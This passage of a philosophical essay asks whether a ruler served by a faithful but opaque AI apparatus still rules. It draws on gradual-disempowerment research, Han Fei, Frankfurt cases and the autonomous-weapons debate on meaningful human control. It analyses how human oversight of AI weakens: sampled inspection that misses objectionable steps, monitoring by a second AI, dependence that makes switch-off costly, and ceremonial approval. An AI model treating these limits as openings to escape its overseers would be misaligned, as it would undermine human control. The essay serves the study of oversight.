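The ruler fits this description closely, except for the claim that nobody can step in. Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible" on current evidence, but they assess the evidence only for AI systems that seek power, not for the passive route. Their conclusion does not cover a case like his.

They also write that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. That is hard to reconcile with passive loss of control, unless control requires much less than understanding. By their definition, developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The ruler can steer the apparatus, since he will get bread at 12 coins instead of 10 if he asks for it. But he could not have predicted which mills it would close, so it is unclear whether he has lost control by their definition.

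In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen to a whole society. Like Forethought, they start from the state's dependence on people, which they think is partly why states have served human interests. As AI systems take over people's work, politicians might still appear to make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them, and what the law already is. Officials can answer questions about their work, but an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for humans to review without more AI. People would hold sovereignty "nominally", and high-level decisions could become disconnected from citizens "and even politicians".

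Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with citizens and humanity, not with an autocrat's own position. They argue that states will adopt AI partly because AI systems, if humans successfully control them, do not form independent power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of conviction. This is roughly the condition of faithfulness, and it would attract an autocrat in the Czar's position as Mill describes it. Another reason is competition, since a country that insists on human judgement in its armed forces or its economy may fall behind one that does not.

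Competition weakens the claim that the ruler remains ignorant by choice. A king who never reads the forty pages because he trusts their author could start reading tomorrow. But if his rivals act on plans that no human can follow, he may lose a war by insisting on plans he can understand.

They also compare people in an economy run by AI systems to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them. The comparison does not fit the ruler, who lacks understanding but still has influence, and this is the main difficulty in applying their argument to him. In their account, citizens lose influence because the state no longer needs them, but a faithful apparatus keeps serving the ruler whether or not it needs him.

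*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about laboratories, argues that a person's approval of an AI system's recommendation has substance only if that person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise, approval risks becoming "ceremonial". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that reviewers in general need adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. By these standards, most of the ruler's approvals are ceremonial. He can stop any plan by refusing it, but he has neither the time to examine 40,000 steps a day nor the competence to follow the reasons for many of them.

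### What the ruler has lost

Someone who thinks the ruler still governs can accept all of this and point to the table. With a faithful apparatus, he gets 90 out of a possible 100 while understanding nothing, so losing real authority does him little harm. A ruler with loosely aligned servants would get only 42.4, even if he understood one plan in ten and so had more real authority. On this reply, a ruler mainly needs servants who want what he wants, and his own knowledge is mostly a defence against servants who don't.

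The reply works if power is getting the outcomes one wills, because the payoff in Aghion and Tirole's model measures only how good the outcome is for the principal and gives no value to deciding. If a trustee invests an heir's fortune perfectly and always in the heir's interest, the heir is rich and has nothing to complain about, but the trustee manages the money. The claim that the ruler rules in name only is likewise about who decides, so a high payoff does not refute it.

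The reply also depends on two assumptions in the model. One is that α is 1, which the ruler must take on trust. The other is that one project is already best for the principal before she has studied any of them, so the agent can find it for her. If what the ruler would want depends on reasons he cannot grasp, as with the mills, there may be no best plan to find.

But this view has a serious weakness, because it seems to apply to everyone who has ever governed. If a ruler has no real authority over a decision he does not understand, then Frederick had none over most of what happened in Prussia, even when his officials obeyed him, and a modern president has none over most of what her government does. Aghion and Tirole make the same point about presidents, but they do not conclude that presidents hold only a title.

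People who hold the view can answer that a ruler gains or loses real authority one decision at a time. The ruler understands what it means for a loaf to cost less than 10 coins but not why the mills should close, so he has real authority over the first decision and not the second. A president who understands the few decisions that matter most may keep enough authority to govern, even if she knows nothing about the rest. On this answer, whether a ruler governs depends on how much of what matters is decided by the orders he understands, and how much by the choices the apparatus makes in carrying them out.

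A more capable apparatus is likely to make more of the decisions itself. Clumsy officials need detailed orders, and a ruler decides a good deal by writing them. A brilliant and faithful apparatus can act on almost any instruction, however vague. If he told it only to keep the people content, it would decide whether that required cheap bread, higher wages, more festivals or fewer newspapers. He might be delighted with the result, but he would have decided less than he did when he set the price of bread.

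Aghion and Tirole argue that a principal who understands what her agents are doing may still choose to overrule them only in important matters, so that they keep showing initiative. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she knows what she is letting pass. The ruler could also leave small matters alone, but he would depend on the apparatus to learn which matters were small.

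## The view that being able to step in is enough

Presidents and kings have always left most matters to other people without ceasing to rule. A natural explanation is that they could have taken any of those matters back. On this view the ruler doesn't need to make a decision, or even understand it, so long as he could step in and change it.

A person has *exercised control* when his own decisions shape what happens, and *reserve control* when he could step in but does not. In the bread example, the ruler exercises control over the price when he sets it at 10 coins. When he reads that the apparatus has closed two mills and does nothing, he has reserve control over the mills if he could have had them reopened. His decisions directly shape very few of the 40,000 daily steps, so any control he has over the rest is reserve control.

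### Standing by

Philip Pettit calls this kind of power *invigilation*. A invigilates B when A watches B's choice, leaves it alone if he likes it, and would interfere if he did not. A may do nothing for years and still have power over B all that time, because B can choose only what A will tolerate. Dahl measured power by the difference that someone's action makes, but an invigilator can have power without acting.

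Pettit is a neorepublican, one of a group of philosophers who think that being free means having no master. They often discuss a slave owner who is too kind or too lazy to give orders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), they hold that his power lies in his capacity to interfere, not his willingness. Other theorists think that domination exists only when someone exercises power. Pettit also applies the idea of power as a capacity to people who ought to have power. In the handout for a lecture on democracy, Pettit (2024) writes that citizens can control how their government behaves "on an active or standby basis".

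A famous thought experiment has the same structure, although it concerns blame rather than power. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagines that a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide as Black wishes, Black does nothing. Otherwise, Black will use a threat, a potion or hypnosis, or tamper with Jones's brain, to make Jones decide that way. As it happens, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes.

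Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible for his act, even though he could not have done otherwise. The example suggests two answers to the question of who rules. Black gets his way whatever Jones is inclined to do, which looks like power. But Jones is the one who acted, and everything happened as it would have without Black. If the ruler is Black and the apparatus is Jones, the ruler could have kept the mills open if he had wanted to, but the apparatus closed them.

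John Martin Fischer discusses a more elaborate case in *Responsibility and Control*, in which Black is a neurosurgeon who operates on Jones. Fischer too stresses that the arrangements for stopping Jones play no part in what Jones actually decides. He and Mark Ravizza later called what Jones has *guidance control*, which is steering what actually happens. Jones lacks *regulative control*, which also includes being able to make it go otherwise. They illustrate the difference with a learner in a car that has dual controls. She turns right because she wants to, and the instructor lets her. If she had tried to turn left, he would have used his own wheel to take the car right. She therefore has guidance control of the car but not regulative control.

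The apparatus is in the learner's seat, because it steers the grain trains, and the ruler sits beside it. (Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to have taken responsibility for the way it makes decisions, and it is doubtful that an AI system could do that.) The ruler does not strictly have regulative control either, since Fischer and Ravizza reserve the term for someone who guides the car and could also guide it elsewhere. He has at most the ability to make things go otherwise.

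Still, the view is attractive because most people would say that a driving instructor is in charge of the car while the learner drives.

### Han Fei's ruler who does nothing

Han Fei, a Chinese thinker who died in 233 BCE, proposed that kings rule in roughly this way. Few writers have worried as much about how a king can keep his authority, yet he advised kings not to act. In passages translated in Yuri Pines's *Submerged by Absolute Power* (2013), Han Fei explains that a king who tried to inspect a hundred officials in person would run out of daylight. The officials would also embellish whatever he looked at, and talk more if he tried to think the matter through.

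Han Fei therefore advises the king to leave the planning to his ministers and keep control of rewards and punishments. Each minister says what he will accomplish, and the king gives him a task that fits his words. The king later compares the result with what the minister said, rewarding him if they match and punishing him if they don't. He executes anyone who goes beyond the duties of his office. Han Fei says that even an ignorant king can correct ministers who know more than he does, and that he will get the credit for successes while they take the blame for failures.

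The method works surprisingly well for an opaque apparatus. The ruler cannot follow the forty pages on the mills, but he can order the apparatus to end every such document with a forecast he can follow, for example that bread will stay below 10 coins and no more than 300 millers will lose their jobs. In the spring he compares the forecast with what happened and learns whether the apparatus's plans have the results it predicted, without having to understand why closing mills keeps bread cheap. But he can check only what the forecast covers, and a forecast about mills would not cover a seed store in the north.

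The ruler also needs someone to tell him what happened. Pines makes this objection to Han Fei. The king has to judge his ministers by their results, but only the ministers and people like them can report the results. Han Fei spends most of his book warning the king that they are plotting against him, and he never says where else the facts would come from.

Pines thinks Han Fei intended this, knowing that a hereditary throne would usually go to a mediocre man and wanting to stop that man from doing damage. Han Fei told the king to hide his likes and dislikes, to distrust his own judgement, and to reward and punish only as impartial laws required. The king's office became all-powerful, but the king had almost nothing left to decide and was "completely submerged by the system which he ostensibly runs". The sinologist A.C. Graham, whom Pines quotes, wrote that an "elementary computer" could do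 what remained of the king's job, and wondered whether the real rulers were the ministers. In the bread example, computers do the ministers' work, and the ruler is left with the job that Graham thought a computer could do.

Pines is arguing against Hsiao Kung-chuan, a historian of Chinese thought. Hsiao saw Han Fei as a defender of despotism whose system would work only under an exceptionally gifted king.

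Even if Pines is right, his argument counts only partly against reserve control. Han Fei's king disappears largely because he gives up acting on his own preferences. A man who may step in only when a rule tells him to has passed his discretion to whoever wrote the rule. The ruler in the bread example has kept his discretion, and he can reopen a mill because his grandfather built it. Han Fei also wanted the king to hide his wishes, for fear that ministers would use them to manipulate him. A faithful apparatus would use them to serve him better, so this ruler should state them as often as he can. He doesn't need punishments either, because the apparatus is not motivated by rank or salary and will change course if he tells it he objects.

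Although the apparatus is loyal, the ruler depends on it for his facts just as the king depended on others for his. Treacherous ministers only made the king's dependence worse.

### What it takes to be able to step in

"Could step in" has to mean more than that stepping in is possible. Keith Dowding, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that for any person there is always some group of others who could stop him from doing a given thing. If that were enough for control, the ruler's subjects would control him, because they could stop him by marching on the palace together.

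Black and the driving instructor have much more than a bare possibility. Black watches Jones closely, he can tell what Jones is about to decide, and his methods work. The instructor sees the road, knows a wrong turning from a right one, and has a wheel of his own. Neither of them has to wreck anything in order to intervene. Reserve control therefore seems to have three conditions:

- **Seeing.** The ruler must find out what the apparatus does, or enough of it.
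- **Recognising.** He must be able to tell, when he sees a step, that he would reject it.
- **Stopping.** He must be able to prevent or reverse the step without ruining himself.

An opaque apparatus makes it hard for a ruler to know when to step in. If too much happens for him to follow, he does not see the step he would object to. If he cannot follow the reasons for a step, he may see it without knowing that he would object. Even when he does know, stopping it may be hard because he has come to depend on the apparatus.

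Frankfurt says little about how Black sees and recognises what Jones is going to choose, except that Black is "an excellent judge of such things". In a footnote he suggests how Black might do it. Jones might have faced the same choice many times, and his face might always have twitched before he chose one way and never before he chose the other. Some philosophers object, as *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains, that Jones could have avoided giving the sign that triggers Black's device, so he did have a small alternative.

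The ruler may get no sign that he should step in. A minister planning to betray him might sweat or avoid his eye, but an AI system that obeys him has no betrayal to hide. It empties the seed store to carry out his orders, just as it buys grain abroad to carry them out, and the two steps look alike in the records.

### Inspecting 200 steps a day

Suppose that 2% of the steps carry out the ruler's order faithfully but would displease him if he understood them. That is 800 steps a day. He can't read all 40,000, so he has the apparatus pick 200 at random and reads those. Let r be the chance that he recognises an objectionable step when he reads it. Each step he reads then has a 0.02 × r chance of being one that he catches, and the chance that he catches at least one in a day is:

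1 − (1 − 0.02r)²⁰⁰

| How often he recognises an objectionable step | Chance of catching at least one in a day | Average number caught in a day, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 98% | 4 |
| One time in ten | 33% | 0.4 |
| One time in a hundred | 4% | 0.04 |

If he always recognises what he would reject, checking a small sample is nearly certain to reveal something. If he recognises it one time in a hundred, he will catch something about once every 25 days, and on the other days he will probably conclude that all is well. He then resembles a weapons operator who approves each target without really deciding.

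More inspectors could read more steps, but they would not be better at recognising objectionable ones. A hundred inspectors who each read 200 steps, and who recognise an objectionable step one time in a hundred, would together have about the same 98% chance of catching at least one as a single ruler who reads 200 steps and always recognises them. To do this, the inspectors would have to read half of everything the apparatus did that day. They would also have to recognise what the ruler would object to, which may differ from their own objections.

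He could instead read fewer steps more carefully. In an hour he can glance at 360 steps for ten seconds each, or study 12 for five minutes each. If a glance gives him a one in a hundred chance of recognising a bad step, he has a 7% chance of catching one in an hour of glancing. If five minutes is always enough to recognise a bad step, he has a 22% chance in an hour of study. Study is better here, but only if he can understand a step in five minutes. He might not understand the reasons for closing the mills even if he had a month.

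Even in the best row of the table, the ruler stops only 4 objectionable steps out of 800, but he has more control than that figure suggests. Because the apparatus is faithful, an objection to one step stops every step of the same kind. If he comes across the seed store and says that nobody is to take seed grain, the apparatus will stop taking it everywhere.

Suppose the 800 daily steps fall into 20 kinds of 40 each, and an objection to one step ends its kind for good. A ruler who always recognises what he would reject will very probably have ended all 20 kinds within a month. One who recognises it one time in ten will have ended about 17 by the end of a ninety-day winter, and one who recognises it one time in a hundred will have ended about 3. So a ruler with fairly modest powers of recognition can stop much of what he would reject when the apparatus learns from each objection. This is the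 best reason to think that reserve control could survive even when much of the apparatus is opaque to him.

The calculation assumes that if he misses a step today, he might notice it tomorrow. That would be true if he missed it because he was tired or in a hurry. But "one time in ten" could also mean that he always recognises 2 of the 20 kinds and never recognises the other 18, because he cannot understand the reasons for objecting to them. His chance of catching something on the first day would still be 33%. He would soon get rid of those two kinds and then find nothing wrong, just as if he had got rid of all 20, but the other 18 would continue for the rest of his reign.

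A faithful apparatus could also choose the sample for him. If it picked the 200 steps he was most likely to dislike, and half of them really were objectionable, a ruler who recognised only one in a hundred objectionable steps would still have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But a faithful apparatus tries to avoid steps it expects him to dislike, or asks him about them first. Many of the objectionable steps that remain, such as the seed store, are there because it was confident he wouldn't mind, so it would have no reason to put them in the sample.

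The ruler might have a second AI system watch the first, much as Black can leave the watching to a device. This works well for objections he can state in advance. A system told never to let anyone take seed grain can check all 40,000 steps, and he needn't recognise anything himself. For objections he has not thought of, the second system has to guess what he would mind, as the first did. The two might guess differently, which would be useful, but he would then have to judge which was right about him.

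### What it costs to switch the apparatus off

Even if the ruler sees a step and knows that he rejects it, he must still be able to stop it without consequences he cannot accept.

Overruling the apparatus will often have only minor consequences. If the ruler tells it to leave a village its seed, it will find the grain elsewhere. Reversing a decision that is tied to many others is harder. The apparatus may report that reopening the mills would raise bread to 14 coins, because the flour contracts and the loans to the other mills all assume that they stay closed. Since the apparatus is faithful, this is its honest estimate. But the ruler cannot check the figure, so he relies on the apparatus to tell him the consequences of overruling it.

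If he comes to doubt how the apparatus works in general, his last resort is to switch it off. The harm this does depends on who is left to do the work. In the first year, the ministry of grain still has its clerks, and switching off might mean three weeks of bread at 15 coins. He can bear that, so he can refuse anything he minds more than three weeks of expensive bread. Ten years later the clerks have retired, nobody else knows how to feed the capital, and switching off means famine. He can now use the switch only against something he minds more than a famine. The switch still works, but he has to put up with more every year.

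If Weber's remark about slaves is right, the apparatus gains no power by becoming indispensable. But the ruler can still lose power by depending on it, even if no one else gains that power. In the same way, a man trapped in his house by a flood loses some of his freedom, though no one gains it.

Someone could reply that the ruler can still switch the systems off, even if doing so would have terrible consequences. Frankfurt considers a similar reply in an earlier version of his example, where someone threatens Jones with a penalty so harsh that any reasonable man would give in. One might say that Jones can still defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt does not settle whether this is the sense of "can" that matters. Instead, he introduces Black, who can make it impossible for Jones to do otherwise in any sense of "can".

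Both senses matter to the ruler, for different purposes. If he is prepared to ruin himself, he can end anything the apparatus does, and that power is worth having in a true catastrophe. But government mostly consists of smaller matters, such as who gets the flour and which merchants the police visit, and a switch that would starve the capital gives him no control over those. He could also probably use it only once, since he may not stay in office after starving his capital.

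The ruler can limit the harm from switching the apparatus off if he plans ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a distinction between merely possible and latent teams, which the political theorist Frank Lovett drew for a different purpose. A merely possible team is a set of people who could act together if they managed to organise themselves. A latent team has already organised itself, or is about to, and its members can count on one another to join in. Retired clerks scattered across the country are a merely possible team. Clerks who still run one province's grain supply by hand, and who practise taking over the capital's for a week every summer, are a latent team. With them in place, the ruler could switch the apparatus off and expect people to still be fed.

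If the apparatus is better at the work than the clerks are, people in that province will pay more for bread every winter, and the summer rehearsal will cause visible shortages in the capital. In return, the ruler gets the ability to refuse things that he has so far had no wish to refuse. The better the apparatus serves him, the harder it will be to justify this arrangement to himself in any given year.

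## Meaningful human control in the debate over autonomous weapons

A ruler who keeps his clerks in practice can manage with the AI systems switched off, but he still has to know when to switch them off. Soldiers have the same difficulty with weapons that find and attack targets on their own. Campaigners, diplomats and defence officials have argued for more than a decade about what a human must know and do to count as controlling such a weapon. They had soldiers and civilians in mind, so applying their standards to a ruler extends them beyond their original purpose.

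### The light and the button

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. A doctrine note his ministry published in 2011 had described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. But according to the note, letting the aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

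The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from Article 36's reply to these statements, *Killer Robots* (2013). Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons, objected that the government's promise of human control meant little without an explanation. However autonomous a weapon is, a human always sets the parameters of its mission, and Article 36 thought this alone was clearly not enough.

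This objection also applies to the bread order. Chin and colleagues hold that someone who sets a goal and reliably achieves it is in control, even if a machine does everything in between. But Article 36's reasoning implies that a ruler who names a price and leaves the rest to the apparatus has only set the parameters.

Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats in Geneva, gave an example of a human without meaningful control. He presses a fire button every time a light comes on, and has no other information. The weapon never fires without him, and he could refuse to press the button, but as long as he follows the light, whoever controls it decides when the weapon fires.

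The phrase "meaningful human control" was useful to diplomats because it rested on two premises that few of them would dispute. Article 36 (2016) explained that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a human who presses a button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not exercise enough control. States therefore have to say how much control is enough, and "meaningful" is a placeholder until they do. Article 36 admits that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have been just as vague.

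According to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), the phrase "meaningful human control" had become a major theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by May 2014. Article 36 had asked for control "over individual attacks", but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping those words, which left it unclear what the human was supposed to control.

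### What each wording requires a human to understand

Article 36's first paper listed three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and those planning the attack must have adequate information, the operator must start the attack by a positive action, and the people responsible must be accountable for the outcome. The information must cover the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects, and why any specific object was suggested as a target.

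Horowitz and Scharre, who worked on military autonomy at an American think tank, wanted a definition that fitted weapons already in use. Another group of campaigners had asked for a commander with "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, who could call off the attack at any moment. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have used weapons without complete awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock cannot be called back. Their own definition requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions; that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and that the weapon has been designed and tested for effective control and its operators are trained.

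The American wording is looser. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon kept this ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version when it revised the directive in January 2023. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that people should exercise their judgment before they deploy a weapon, because even conventional weapons lack continuous oversight afterwards. The wording may since have changed. The US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a presidential memorandum of 5 June had ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and he worried that a rushed revision would weaken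 the safeguards.

| Wording | What the human does | What the human must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Starts the attack and answers for it | The target area, the aims, the effects, and why each object was suggested as a target |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Makes a conscious decision, after training, with a tested weapon | Enough about the target, weapon and context to judge whether the attack is lawful |
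| US directive, January 2023 | Exercises "appropriate levels" of judgment | Left open by the main policy sentence |

None of these wordings requires anyone to follow a machine's calculations. Article 36 came closest in 2016, when it asked for transparent technology, meaning that "practical users can understand how it works". Horowitz and Scharre expect less. They describe a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy too far away to see. Everything he knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile, yet they consider him in control. Unlike the man with the light, he combines the readings with what he knows about the weapon and the situation, and judges whether to fire.

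Like the pilot, the ruler sees what he governs only through instruments. But the pilot has learned in training how the missile behaves and where it fails. The ruler knows that the apparatus keeps bread cheap, but not that its information about villages is unreliable.

The test of lawfulness also gives the pilot help that the ruler lacks. A commander can compare an attack with rules that other people have written. The ruler would need enough information to judge whether he himself would want the mills closed, and neither he nor anyone else has written that down.

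Horowitz and Scharre allow one person to rely on others. A pilot may bomb a fixed target that lawyers, staff and commanders chose without him. They think this is acceptable as long as each person answers for his own part, but add that relying on others does not mean trusting them blindly. A king who left the grain supply to a minister could defend himself on these grounds, since the minister knew why the mills had closed. If the apparatus closes them for reasons no human can follow, the ruler has no one to rely on for the understanding he lacks.

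The ruler's claim to control is strongest under the American wording, because he could argue that someone governing a whole country exercises the appropriate level of judgment by assessing the apparatus before the winter begins. It is weakest under Article 36's wording, which requires him to know why the apparatus chose this particular mill and village.

### How much one decision can cover

Article 36 insisted on meaningful human control over individual attacks because it expected autonomy to broaden what counts as an attack. The laws of war require humans to judge each attack in its circumstances. If a weapon can roam for weeks, an army might start calling the whole deployment one attack and judge it only once. The 2016 paper warns that a large operation could then look permissible because of its broad expected results, while containing many actions that would each break the law.

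The bread order can be counted as one decision at the top or as 3.6 million lower down. It is a success if judged as a single decision, but the decision about the seed store is visible only at the lower level.

Sensor-fused shells, which armies already have, make the same kind of mistake possible. A commander fires one over an area he has chosen, and it attacks the first object that matches a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. Article 36 calls the heat a proxy indicator, and notes that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match it too. "More than a month's supply of grain" is likewise a proxy for hoarding, since it fits both a merchant waiting for the price to rise and a village storing enough food to last until spring.

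According to Article 36, the commander can control such a shell if the area is small and the time short, because he can know what else in the area might match its target description. In equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer time always means less control. By contrast, the rule about grain covers a whole country for a season.

This suggests that the ruler could set the rule separately for each province every month. With twelve provinces, he would make 36 decisions in a three-month winter, and he could study each one with somebody who knows the province and its villages. He would then understand far more about what his rule would affect. But the apparatus would have to wait for him 36 times, and a rule that suited the villages might feed the capital less well.

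### Approval in twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said that for a period early in the war an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong.

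At that speed an officer could approve 50 names in under 17 minutes, and about five of them would be mistakes. The check could hardly have caught any, because it confirmed only that the target was male, which was also true of men the system had wrongly marked as militants. One officer described himself as a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military disputed the account. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. That rule doesn't settle much, since officers can still spend only 20 seconds on the examination, but the 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers describing one phase of one war.

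More time on each name would have helped only if the officers had used it to check something that could turn out to be wrong. The same is true of the ruler when he inspects what his apparatus has done.

People also defer to machines for reasons other than haste. Researchers call excessive trust in an automated system *automation bias*. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, who did an identification task in a national-security setting with suggestions from a human or an AI aid. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and whether the aid was described as highly tested also mattered.

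A ruler who reads one page a day and has seen the apparatus succeed all winter knows a little about it and has good reason to think it well tested. I expect him to defer a great deal, although the participants were ordinary adults doing a short task, and a suspicious autocrat may behave differently. Deference is not always a mistake, since in Aghion and Tirole's model a well-served principal has little reason to check. But if the ruler would have signed almost anything the apparatus gave him, his signature is poor evidence that he made the decision.

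Armies may soon stop requiring a human to approve each attack. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring"; at present, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The future arrangement, which is also how the ruler already governs, would drop Article 36's requirement that a human start each attack.

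### What governments have agreed

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In 2019 its members endorsed guiding principles, including that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". An army could satisfy a narrow reading of this principle by naming an officer to take the blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the consensus goes no further than this principle. Even governments and writers who want to require meaningful human control disagree about what it should involve.

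The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Government experts had already agreed on elements for a possible instrument, and Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol based on them. The conference instead gave the experts two years. According to A News, they will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument that covers how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

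Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and the convention works by consensus. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a Guardian report, says Russia led the opposition with delaying tactics from the first day, while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept.

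The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target humans, as A News also reported. A ban on unpredictable weapons requires someone to understand what a weapon will do, but not why. Outside the weapons talks, the requirement has become stricter. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, apply meaningful human control to AI in general, including in medicine and the courts, and hold that humans must understand how a system makes its decisions and be able to correct it. By that standard, a ruler who cannot understand his AI systems lacks meaningful control over them, though Liu and Xu also say that the concept has no universally accepted definition.

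### Who the standard is for

Horowitz and Scharre name three problems that meaningful human control should solve. The first is accountability, because perhaps no human would be responsible for a failure like the one in Iraq in 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. The second is moral responsibility, because some decisions about killing are moral judgments and a machine cannot bear responsibility for them. The third is controllability, because a weapon that malfunctions could attack many wrong targets. Article 36 adds the protection of civilians, which it thinks suffers when legal judgments become broad and vague.

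These purposes have little to do with who holds power. An autocrat answers to nobody, so he would fail Article 36's accountability requirement even if he understood all 40,000 steps. He would still have more power than a ruler who has to explain himself.

A state could also meet the standard under a ruler who decides nothing. Suppose that clerks in the grain ministry study every important step, know why the apparatus proposes it, approve it and answer for it. Their control would be meaningful even if the ruler did not know who they were. Horowitz and Scharre ask who has control when soldiers storm a building, whether it is the senior commander who sets the rules, the local commander who authorises the mission, or the soldier who fires. They reply that each decision is significant. That is a sensible answer if the aim is to keep humans responsible, but it does not help identify which person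 rules.

Campaigners sometimes talk about power. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) warns that autonomous weapons could decide who lives and who dies, which it calls "a power previously reserved for humans". The warning contrasts humans with machines and does not distinguish between one human and another.

The man who presses a button whenever a light comes on is still relevant to the ruler, because the reason for denying that the man is in control doesn't depend on there being victims. The reason would be the same if his button released grain. He presses because the light is on, whatever turned it on. A ruler who signs forty pages because the apparatus has put them in front of him is doing much the same thing.

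Unlike the man in the example, the ruler at least partly decides what turns on the light, a difference the campaigners had no reason to consider. The apparatus brings him plans that it predicts will serve his wishes. If he wanted expensive bread, it would bring him different plans, although he has never seen how it chooses them.

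## What the tracking and tracing conditions say about the ruler

If the ruler wanted something else, the apparatus would bring him different plans, but he does not understand where the plans come from. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), an influential account, treats this kind of responsiveness and understanding as separate conditions, called *tracking* and *tracing*, and requires a system to meet both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had weapons and self-driving cars in mind, so applying the conditions to a ruler extends their account.

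### Tracking

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a woman is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While she is making coffee, rain stops play and the BBC switches to last year's final between the same two players. She returns to see Federer serving for the match and switches off the television, sure that he has won. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and justified, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

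Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask the same of an autonomous system. Its picture of the world must follow the facts, and its behaviour must follow the relevant reasons of the relevant humans. For the bread order, this gives three tests:

- If the ruler did not want bread below 10 coins, the apparatus would not keep it there.
- If he wanted it and circumstances were different, with a late harvest or a frozen port, the apparatus would still keep it there.
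- If a full barn held seed and not a merchant's hoard, the apparatus would register the difference.

A faithful and capable apparatus passes the first two tests. It need not pass them every time, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for probabilistic systems and suggest setting a reasonable threshold. But if the apparatus seizes every store that holds more than a month's supply, it fails the third test, because it responds to the size of a store and not to its purpose. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

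A faithful apparatus can still fail to track the ruler's reasons. Christiano's assistant was trying to please his employer when he bought apples, but he would have bought them whether or not the employer preferred them. Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, while tracking concerns whether its behaviour would change if the ruler's reasons did. To track those reasons, the apparatus must also know the ruler and his country well. I assume from here on that it mostly does.

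### Tracing

A drunk driver who hits someone may have been unable to control the car, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems that many people build and use. They require that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame her for what it does.

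Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, describe this as a moral and technical understanding and illustrate it with a thermometer. Someone who has never heard that mercury expands would not properly understand the instrument, even though its readings follow the temperature.

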